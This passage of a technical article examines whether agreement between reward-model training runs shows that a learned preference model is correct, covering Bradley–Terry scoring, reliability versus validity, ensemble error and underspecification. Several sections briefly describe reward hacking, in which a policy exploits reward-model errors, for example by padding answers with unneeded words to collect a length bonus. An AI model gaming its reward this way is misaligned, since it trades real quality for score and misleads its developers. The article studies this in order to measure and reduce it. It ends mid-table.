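# Does Seed Stability Show That a Learned Preference Model Is Correct?

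## What a reward model learns and what "correct" can mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons and then use its scores to steer a language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Other stages train on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems, and the reward model covers what no program can check, such as tone, style and helpfulness.

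Training a reward model involves random choices, which are set by a number called the seed. Runs that differ only in their seed usually reach nearly the same test accuracy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to collect preference data, the average scores of five such runs on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, had a standard deviation of 0.011. Whether this agreement, called seed stability, is a sign that the model is correct depends on what the model is trained to fit and on what "correct" means for a model of preferences.

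### From a human choice to a score

A training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a human rater chose. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A explains in three sentences how air scatters light, answer B says that the sky reflects the sea, and the rater picks A. The record contains only that choice, not how good A is or why the rater picked it.

To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests:

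P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.82, so the model predicts that about four in five raters would choose A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with a strength proportional to the probability the model gave the other answer, which is 0.18 if the rater chose A and 0.82 if the rater chose B.

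A reward model is usually a language model with a small change. In the standard design Lambert describes, developers add a linear layer that takes the model's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs a single number. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Its reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward model's data covered 33,000 prompts. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons.

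To measure test accuracy, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, counts a prediction as correct when the human-preferred answer gets the strictly higher score. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a pair scored 2.0 against 0.5 counts the same as a pair scored 0.51 against 0.50.

The formula also relies on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and choices are independent of one another and of who did the rating. Real raters often break them. Suppose half of them like brief answers and half like thorough ones. On a pair that splits them evenly, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. The model should also give equal scores when every rater finds the two answers equally good, so the scores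 don't show whether raters are divided or indifferent. A run with another seed would fit the same equal scores.

For many uses, how a reward model ranks answers matters more than the exact probabilities it gives. Sun and Shen argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that later optimisation only needs a reward model that ranks answers as the true reward would, and that Bradley–Terry training is one of several ways to get that ranking.

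### Why raw scores from two runs do not compare

Since only the difference between scores enters the formula, any number added to both scores cancels. In *Helping or Herding?*, a study of reward models at Google, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and C(x) is a constant that may differ between prompts. The models r and r′ make identical predictions and have identical loss. For example, one run may score the two answers about the sky 2.0 and 0.5 while another scores them −3.0 and −4.5, and both predict A with probability 0.82.

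The comparisons don't determine C(x), so its value can differ between runs. Two runs can therefore give answer A raw scores that differ by 5.0 even though they agree completely about the choice. Two runs can also give A the same score but disagree about whether it beats B. Statistics across several runs have the same problem. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has a different constant.

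Their remedy is a loss term that penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the pair centred near zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses the same term so that the spread between models reflects uncertainty rather than arbitrary offsets. The InstructGPT team shifted all scores by the same constant so that answers written by its raters averaged zero. This sets the overall level but does not remove the offsets between prompts. Anyone comparing finished models can avoid the problem by using only quantities in which C(x) cancels, such as score differences between answers to the same prompt, the order of those answers, or the top-ranked answer.

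### What the seed controls

A developer trains a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model on preference data. The fine-tuning seed sets the starting values of any newly added weights and the order of the training examples. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated these two effects in BERT, a small language model of that period. They fine-tuned it hundreds of times on each of four datasets, changing only the seeds, and found that starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation in results. The seed has the same two effects in current methods that train a small set of added weights and leave the rest of the network fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the seed this way and compares changing it to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

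Repeating a run with the same seed does not reproduce it exactly, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. This effect was small in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where five reruns of a single seed had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with 0.011 for five different seeds. On the part of the test that deals with near-equal answers, the standard deviations were 0.008 for the same seed and 0.072 for different seeds, so a stable average can hide a category in which the seed matters a lot.

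The pretraining seed is used earlier, when the language model itself is trained. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed that set the entire network's starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned every version with five fine-tuning seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining, so an ordinary seed test varies only the fine-tuning seed. The raters, their instructions, the prompts and the collected comparisons stay the same in every run, whichever seed is varied.

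### How developers use the finished model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The policy, the language model that writes the answers, produces n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. C(x) doesn't affect which answer is kept, because all n answers share a prompt. Selection does shift the output away from what the policy would normally write. Researchers measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

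Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To keep the policy from drifting without limit, developers subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

Raising λ keeps the policy closer to where it began but limits how much reward it can gain. A constant C(x) doesn't change which policy is best under this formula, because it adds the same amount whatever the policy writes.

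The reward model was fitted to a fixed collection of answers, but both uses have it score answers that were selected for its high scores or produced by a policy trained to get them. Eisenstein and colleagues describe this as semi-adversarial, because the policy can exploit any error that raises a score.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists distinguish between the reliability and the validity of a measurement. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree with one another, and validity is how well a measurement tracks what it is supposed to measure. Chapman University's *The Quality of Measurements* gives the example of a bathroom scale. If it shows the same weight each time you step on it, it is reliable, but if that weight is always 10 pounds too high, the scale is not valid.

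The two words correspond to two kinds of error. Random error pushes some readings up and others down, so it causes scatter, and averaging many readings reduces it. Systematic error pushes every reading the same way, so it causes no scatter, and averaging a thousand readings from the faulty scale gives a very precise weight that is still 10 pounds too high. Detecting systematic error requires a reference outside the scale. The US Office of Research Integrity, in *2.2 Accuracy (i.e., Validity)*, suggests placing a known 25-pound weight on the scale and checking whether it reads 25.

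A reward model that adds the same amount C(x) to every answer to a prompt x still ranks the answers correctly, just as a scale that adds 10 pounds to everybody still ranks people correctly by weight. Systematic error is harmful when it depends on the answer. A scale that adds 10 pounds only to people wearing boots gives perfectly repeatable readings, but it ranks a person in boots above someone in socks who is less than 10 pounds heavier. A reward model that gives extra points for length or a confident tone makes this kind of error.

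Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computer systems that measure things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They treat validity as a matter of degree that must be argued for with several kinds of evidence. They also warn against checking one unproven measure with another. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, relies on arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, but this agreement would prove little because all of them would miss the same crimes and count the same false arrests.

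Seed stability is a form of reliability, meaning that the same recipe gives the same result when repeated. A scale can also be checked against a known 25-pound weight, but there is no standard answer with a known amount of human preference to check a reward model against. The nearest substitute is human judgement, so the result of the check depends on whose judgement is used and which answers they judge.

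### Three claims in one word

People who call a reward model correct may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that the model predicts new judgements by the same raters on the same kind of answers. The evidence is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are kept out of training and model selection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's reward model had an accuracy of 72.4% for raters whose comparisons were in the training data. Guessing would score 50%, and the raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

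A larger claim is that the scores represent the judgement of the people the model will serve. The InstructGPT team partly tested this by splitting their raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points to 69.6%, which is some reassurance that the model did not just learn individual raters' quirks. The result is weak evidence about the public, because all five groups came from the same pool of about 40 contractors. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The team acknowledges this and does not present these contractors as the right source of preferences.

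Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions seven open reward models represent, most of them from 2023. Elle used each model to score every possible reply to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into a distribution of opinions, and compared it with the replies of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between them. Three of the seven came from a single project, which may account for part of the similarity, and these models were not built to score survey replies. Even so, separately trained models leaned the same way. Retraining one of them with a new seed would be a poor way to detect this shared lean, because detecting it requires asking the groups concerned.

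The strongest claim is that the model still ranks answers correctly after a policy is optimised against it. A model can have high held-out accuracy even if this claim is false. For example, a reward model might add 0.1 points for every extra hundred words. Test-set answers usually differ by only about a hundred words, so a real quality difference worth 0.5 points outweighs the bonus, and accuracy hardly drops. But a policy trained on these scores can learn to add 1,500 unnecessary words and gain 1.5 points. Overoptimisation means pushing a policy towards high reward until true quality levels off or falls, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy alone is not always enough to predict it.

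*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports a similar case. The researchers needed a reward model to label answers for later training and considered Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored higher than their alternative on RewardBench 2. Language models trained on its labels got significantly worse, so the researchers chose the alternative. They mention this only as an early experiment and give no figures, and they used the scores to label training data, not as a live reward. Still, they discovered the problem by training language models on the scores and testing them, after the benchmark had favored Skywork-Reward-V2.

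## What agreement between training runs can and cannot prove

Suppose a developer trains the same reward model twice with different seeds and tests both runs on the same held-out pairs of answers. For each pair, each run prefers one answer, and a human has labeled one as better. Let A be the share of pairs on which the two runs prefer the same answer. The developer can compute A without the labels, and so cannot tell from A alone whether the runs match them.

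### Counting errors in two runs

When the runs disagree about a pair, one of them matches the label and the other misses it. Every disagreement therefore adds exactly one error between the two runs. All other errors come from pairs on which both runs miss the label:

average error = (1 − A)/2 + share of pairs on which both runs are wrong

If two runs agree on a share A of pairs, their average accuracy can be anything from (1 − A)/2 to (1 + A)/2, because exactly one run is right on each pair where they disagree, and both could be right or both wrong wherever they agree. If they agree on only 60% of pairs, their average accuracy is at most 80%. If they agree on 94%, it can be anything from 3% to 97%.

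Suppose A is 0.94 and each run has an accuracy of 70%. The runs disagree on 6% of pairs, so each is wrong alone on 3% and both are wrong on 27%. Each run therefore shares 90% of its errors with the other. Two unrelated judges with 70% accuracy would both be wrong on only 9% of pairs, and they would agree on 58%. "Wrong" here means not matching the recorded label, and since human labels are noisy, some of the 27% may be due to labeling errors.

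Reversing every label shows how little A depends on correctness:

| | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs match the label | 67% | 27% |
| Both runs miss the label | 27% | 67% |
| Only the first run matches | 3% | 3% |
| Only the second run matches | 3% | 3% |
| Agreement between the runs | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy of each run | 70% | 30% |

If a developer accidentally swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" columns of the whole training file, the new models will be exactly as stable as they would have been with the correct file, but they will prefer the worse answer. This happens because the Bradley–Terry loss treats the two answers symmetrically, so each run on the swapped file matches a possible run on the correct file with every score difference reversed.

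Checking a model against held-out labels can expose a mistake that every training run shares, but not one that the raters make consistently. If the raters tend to choose confident answers over true ones, every run can learn this preference. The runs will then agree with each other, and their held-out accuracy will stay high because the same raters produced the held-out labels.

Disagreement between training runs proves that some are wrong. If five runs split three to two on a pair, at least two are wrong, but the split doesn't show which. If all five choose the same answer, they could all be right or all be wrong.

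### A ceiling on validity

Classical test theory, the statistical theory behind psychological tests, has a similar result for scores. It models each measurement X as a stable part T plus random noise E. For a reward model, X can be the difference between the scores one run gives to the two answers in a pair. T is then the average of that difference over all seeds, and E is the run's deviation from that average.

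The theory's term for T, "true score", is misleading here because T is only the score that the training recipe produces on average. If the model from every run gives extra points for length, T includes those points.

Reliability is the share of the variance of X that comes from T, and it equals the correlation between two runs. Validity is the correlation between X and whatever X is supposed to measure, such as how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. As the noise E has nothing to do with human preference, it can only weaken that correlation:

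validity = (correlation of T with human preference) × √reliability

Validity (a run's correlation with human preference) cannot exceed the square root of reliability (the correlation between runs), because a correlation is never greater than 1. If two runs correlate at 0.49, neither can be expected to correlate with human preference above 0.70, so low seed stability is a good reason to distrust a model. But two runs that correlate at 0.98 could have any validity up to 0.99, so high stability doesn't show that a model is correct.

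The actual value depends on how well T tracks human preference, and training more seeds only measures T more precisely. For example, two tape-measure readings of an adult's height correlate almost perfectly, so the formula allows height to be a nearly perfect measure of honesty, even though height doesn't measure honesty.

### Shared and run-specific error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what averaging and disagreement can do when several judges give continuous scores. Their judges can be any models that score answers, including several training runs of one reward model. After putting the scores on a common scale, they split the score that run j gives to answer y into three parts:

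score = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)

Here q is the true quality of the answer, b_j is run j's offset for the prompt x, like C(x) earlier, and e_j is an error that varies with the answer. In the simplest case, e_j = c + u_j, where c is the error shared by all runs and u_j is the error specific to run j. For example, c includes a bonus for length that every run has learned, and u_j includes chance effects of data order.

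If c and the u_j are independent of one another, averaging J runs gives:

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the runs' scores from their mean, with the prompt offsets removed. The shared error c raises the runs' average error but does not affect their disagreement, so runs can agree closely and still have a large average error. They can also differ widely while their average is nearly right.

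The balance between the two kinds of error depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors of two runs. If every run has error variance σ², the formulas become:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ)

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges is the number of judges with independent errors whose average would be as precise as the average of the actual runs. For five runs whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, it is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.19. Averaging the five runs leaves 84% of the error variance of a single run, and only the other 16% appears as disagreement between them. Adding runs barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ = 1.25.

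The ρ in this formula is the correlation between errors, not between scores. Two runs' scores correlate strongly if both runs track quality well or if both make the same mistakes. To tell these cases apart, one must subtract the true quality from each score, which is impossible with the scores alone.

### Why more runs cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove this last point with a short argument. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the possible answers to a prompt. Add h to the true quality, and subtract it from every run's error:

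new quality = q + h, new errors = e_j − h

The two changes cancel, so the scores and every statistic computed from them stay the same, even though the shared error has changed by h.

Suppose that five runs all score long answers one point higher than short ones. Long answers may really be one point better, or they may be no better and all five runs may have the same bias. Both explanations predict exactly the same scores, so more runs cannot show which is correct. Telling them apart requires either evidence from outside the ensemble or an added assumption about how errors arise.

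Shared error matters most when a system selects answers by their scores. In best-of-n sampling, the answer with the highest average score is often one the models overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected loss of quality compared with the best of the n answers is at most 2√(2v log n). For normal errors, v is the variance of the average error. In the example above, using five runs instead of one multiplies v by 0.84, which lowers this limit by only about 8% because the limit is proportional to the square root of v.

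This is an upper limit, and the true loss can be far smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, error correlation and number of answers, with 50,000 prompts for each. The average loss never exceeded 12% of the limit.

### What audits of real models found

Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models from three families: three versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma model and one Mistral model. They used a separate Llama-based model as a proxy for true quality. A panel of four models from all three families had an effective size of only about 1.5. Pairs of DeBERTa models had effective sizes of 1.09 to 1.16, barely more than a single model.

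These figures depend on the stand-in. Its noise enters every judge's measured error in the same way, so it looks like shared error and makes the effective size seem too small. If the stand-in shares a bias with the judges, that bias drops out of the measured errors and makes the effective size seem too large. The models also differed in more than their seeds, so the figures do not directly measure how reruns of one model behave.

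A second audit used a definite test of quality instead of the stand-in. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems, and an answer counted as good only if its final result was correct. The researchers compared every possible panel of the five reward models on 120 of the problems. The full panel selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). Its scores also overstated the quality of the selected answers by less.

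Many errors remained after averaging. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the test problems, but the five-model average picked a correct one for only 10%. None of the more complex methods of combining scores did reliably better than a plain average. The test was unusually hard because correct answers were rare, as the language model solved only about 3% of the problems it attempted.

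Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the error that judges share by using two noisy outside measures of quality, which they call anchors. They compute each judge's error against each anchor, then take the covariance between the two sets of errors. If the anchors' own mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, those mistakes cancel and the true error covariance remains. In simulations, this estimate stayed within 0.002 of the correct value of 0.625, while using a single noisy anchor inflated it.

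The assumption of independence is hard to satisfy outside a simulation. Two learned anchors from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They therefore tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a reward model. Two human raters may also share a bias if both followed the same instructions.

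Afrin and Shihab also turned the two-anchor idea into a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the error of the selected answer. They applied it to the maths problems, with the answer check as one anchor and a learned reward model as the other. The certificate was valid but uninformative in all 855 cases. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. This made the limits as wide as the scoring scale, so they would have held however bad the reward models were. An informative limit would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

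### When disagreement does match error

The best evidence that agreement can reveal accuracy comes from image classifiers. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same images with different seeds and counted how often the two gave an unlabelled test image different labels. This rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the test error, but it was close to the test error itself. For networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, the average test error was 33.7%, and networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of images.

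The result also held approximately for many networks pretrained on another image collection and then tested on a new style of picture. This suggests that it is not peculiar to small networks trained from scratch. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, distinguishes consistency between models from correctness and cites this result as the formal link between them.

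Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, if the runs are calibrated as a group. For pairs of answers, this means that whenever a share q of runs prefers the first answer on a set of pairs, the first answer is the right one in a share q of those pairs.

For two-way choices, the proof considers pairs in which a share q of runs prefer the first answer. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such a pair with probability 2q(1 − q), because either run may be the one that prefers the first answer. The first answer is right in a share q of these pairs, where a random run errs with probability 1 − q. In the remaining share 1 − q, it errs with probability q. The total error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). If 80% of runs prefer the first answer, both disagreement and error are 32%.

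When all the runs prefer the same answer (q = 1), calibration requires that answer always to be right. Assuming calibration therefore means assuming that the runs never all make the same error, but those shared errors are the ones a developer would want to know about. In the earlier example with 94% agreement and 70% accuracy, disagreement would suggest an error rate of 6%, when the real rate is 30%.

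Image classification also suits the method better than pairwise comparison does. With ten classes, two networks that both mislabel a photograph of a cat may still disagree, because one may call it a dog and the other a deer. A comparison has only one wrong answer, so two runs that are both wrong always agree. Disagreement then equals error only if, on average, each run shares exactly half of its errors with the other.

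Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking that the runs are calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and anyone with those labels can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal point out that the disagreement rate is the error that the group of models predicts for itself. This prediction is accurate if the models' confidence is accurate, which disagreement cannot confirm.

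Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration can be assumed. They trained 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images from CIFAR-10 and from CINIC-10, which has the same classes but partly different sources. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, so the assumption was weakest where a warning of errors would be most useful. Even so, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration theory does not explain. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration requires labels, but suggest that it may be safe to assume when the test data resemble the training data.

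*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids some of this problem by starting from a measured accuracy. The paper compares hundreds of networks on familiar and unfamiliar data. In many cases, after a standard rescaling, the networks' accuracy on familiar data had a linear relationship with their accuracy on unfamiliar data, and agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line using agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on unfamiliar data from its known accuracy on familiar data.

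Suppose agreement between runs falls from 94% on familiar pairs to 85% on new ones, and the fitted line has a slope of 1. If accuracy on the familiar pairs was 70%, the method predicts about 50% on the new ones, which is no better than guessing. A fairly small drop in agreement can therefore indicate a large loss of accuracy.

On most of the image sets where the lines matched, the estimates were within about two percentage points of the truth on average. The pattern did not hold on images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, where the average error was about five points. Baek and colleagues do not claim the pattern is universal. Their method also needs labelled familiar data, so it can extend an accuracy measurement to new data but cannot replace one.

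Developers usually fine-tune all runs of a reward model from one pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this setup on image and language models, but not on reward models. Agreement between runs reliably predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data only when the runs began with different random weights in the final layer. When the runs differed only in the order of the data, or in which part of the data they used, they agreed too much on unfamiliar data. On one question-answering test, the average relative error of the accuracy estimate was 3.5% with different starting weights and 9.6% with different data orders. Runs can therefore agree more simply because the developer varied less between them.

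### Whether reward models meet the condition

When human labels are noisy, it is odd to expect reward models to be calibrated between runs. Consider a pair for which 70% of raters prefer the first answer. A well-trained model scores that answer higher, and so does every rerun. The runs agree completely, yet each disagrees with a randomly selected rater 30% of the time. For the runs to be calibrated, their split would have to match the raters', with 30% of runs scoring the second answer higher. A typical run would then disagree with a random rater 42% of the time, so calibration would make individual runs less accurate.

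Annotators disagree often enough in real datasets for this to matter. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) report that, on average, 63% of annotators chose the majority option in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries. A model that always sided with the majority would therefore mispredict 37%, 26% and 16% of individual judgements. If every training run produced that same model, the runs would agree perfectly with one another, and using their disagreement to estimate error would wrongly give zero.

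If "correct" means matching the majority of the whole population of raters, the ideal model has no error either, and the condition holds. But a developer with only one or a few ratings per pair doesn't know for certain what the majority prefers, and seed agreement doesn't show whether the runs have learned the majority's view or some other consistent preference.

Halpern and colleagues show that a group of reward models can reflect divided opinion when trained specifically to do so. They wanted the share of models preferring an answer to equal the share of annotators who prefer it. Using data with several ratings per pair, they fit each new model to the gap left by the earlier models. Two to four such models came closer to the annotators' shares than any single model could, even one that always chose the majority's answer. These models differ because the training method gives each a different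 target, whereas all runs in a seed test have the same target.

Calibration could also hold if the probabilities that a single reward model predicts match the shares of raters who choose each option, even if reruns never disagree about the order. The proof by Jiang and colleagues covers this case too, with choices drawn at random from the model's probabilities in place of separate runs.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models often fail this test as well. Raters had conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding cases with only slight preferences. Reward models trained in the standard way favoured one answer about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where the raters agreed. When most raters called a pair a tie, a reward model should ideally give each answer a probability of 0.50. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B,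 a leading reward model at the time, gave its preferred answer an average of 0.76, compared with 0.84 where the raters agreed on a winner.

Part of the problem comes from reducing several ratings to one majority label before training. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every rating instead, the average probability for ties in MultiPref fell from 0.66 to 0.58. Developers can also correct the probabilities after training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) did this for open reward models by grouping similar predictions and replacing them with the frequencies observed in half the dataset. The corrected probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies, but the correction required preference labels, which an estimate from disagreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

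A developer with held-out labels can test the condition by taking the pairs on which all runs agree and counting how often the label matches. If the match rate is well below 100%, disagreement between runs will understate the error. A low rate is likely with ordinary preference labels, because raters often disagree with one another. Two runs as accurate as InstructGPT's reward model (72.4%) would have to disagree on 27.6% of pairs for disagreement to equal error.

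Even a successful test applies only to the kind of comparisons it included. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a language model standing in for human raters may be calibrated on one collection of comparisons but not on another that an algorithm has selected. Optimising a policy against a reward model similarly changes the answers the reward model has to score, so the developer would need new human judgements of those answers to repeat the test.

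## Running a seed test: what to vary and what to measure

In a seed test, the developer trains the same reward model several times with different seeds and compares the results. The developer must also decide what else to vary between runs and which results to compare, and a poor choice can make an unstable model look stable. Much of the guidance comes from research on image and language classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain many times.

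### Many models that fit equally well

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because the procedure has no way to select the ones that behave well.

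D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic as one example. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.3 per day if β = 0.5 and D = 5, or if β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both versions fit the early data, but the standard equations put the peak at 23% of the population infected in the first case and 40% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting began. Similarly, the seed of a neural network sets the starting point for its training.

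Their protocol starts by training several models that differ only in a small, arbitrary choice such as the seed. After confirming that the models have nearly equal test accuracy, they run stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to reveal a behaviour that ordinary test accuracy does not check. They use three kinds:

- A stratified test splits ordinary test data into groups and compares the results. For a reward model, the groups could be medical questions and requests for poems.
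- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as answers written by a newer policy.
- A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, repeating a paragraph of an answer should not raise its score.

A wide spread on a stress test isn't enough to show underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues also check whether ordinary accuracy predicts which runs do well, since a developer could then keep the most accurate run. They also check that the differences are systematic, because small groups vary more by chance. In their study of ten classifiers of skin conditions, accuracy within some skin types varied more between runs than overall accuracy did. They shuffled the skin-type labels and recalculated the spread to see how much of it chance could explain. Chance could plausibly explain the spread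 for a group of 437 images (p = 0.29), but less plausibly for one of 798 (p = 0.03).

### Two case studies

In one case study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection with different seeds. Average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies were most accurate on the pixelated ones.

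They also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier, all starting from the same pretrained weights, as reward model runs usually do. Accuracy was 86.2% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on images with very low contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Better pretraining greatly raised accuracy on damaged images but did not remove the differences between runs.

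The other case study concerns gender stereotypes in the small language model BERT. The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate.

In each sentence of the stress test, a pronoun could refer to someone named by profession or to someone else, and the rest of the sentence settled which. For each profession, the researchers measured how much switching the pronoun's gender changed the model's prediction, then correlated these changes with the percentage of US workers in each profession who are women. A model that ignored the stereotype would have a correlation near zero. Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to test accuracy (rank correlation 0.08). On a second task,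 judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version tended to have similar correlations, especially on the pronoun task. A developer who varied only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have missed part of the range.

### Failing differently and failing alike

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which the wrong behaviour improves performance on the training data. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs. Doctors had marked suspicious lesions with surgical ink, and the network learned to rely on the marks. Because the marks reflected the doctors' judgement, using them improved accuracy on the test photographs, so any well-trained rerun would learn to use them too. The marks would be missing in a clinic where the network was supposed to make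 the judgement itself.

Suppose a developer tests five runs of a reward model on pairs in which the worse answer is also the longer one. If the runs score 85%, 60%, 75%, 55% and 80%, the training data do not determine how the model treats length, and some runs have learned a better rule than others. The developer could look for an extra training constraint that favours the better rule, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce ordinary accuracy. If all five runs score 55%, the problem is probably in the comparisons or the task, and the developer has to change those.

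The spread between runs shows only the first problem. The developer notices the second because the pairs come with correct answers, and one run would have been enough for that.

A narrow spread is also weak evidence that a procedure is fully specified. Varying the seed produces only some of the models that would fit equally well, so D'Amour and colleagues call their protocol a conservative indicator.

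### Repeating pretraining 25 times

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) extended this work in *The MultiBERTs* by pretraining 25 copies of BERT with different starting weights and data orders. They wanted researchers to be able to tell whether a finding was true of the training procedure or only of one trained model. Nobody could tell this for most published claims about BERT, because those claims relied on a single public copy.

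They tested the copies on a similar pronoun task with 60 occupations, training five pronoun classifiers on top of each copy. Accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation with real employment figures ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed. Someone who had tested only one copy could have reported almost no stereotyping or a great deal of it, and would not have seen a problem in the accuracy.

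These are small models by current standards, but newer ones show a milder form of the same pattern. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models with three seeds and found that measures of cognitive bias varied somewhat more between seeds than scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU did.

### Choosing what to vary

Comparing runs can reveal only errors that depend on something that differs between the runs. The table lists the main things to vary, roughly in order of how much each can reveal.

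| What changes between runs | What all the runs still share |
|---|---|
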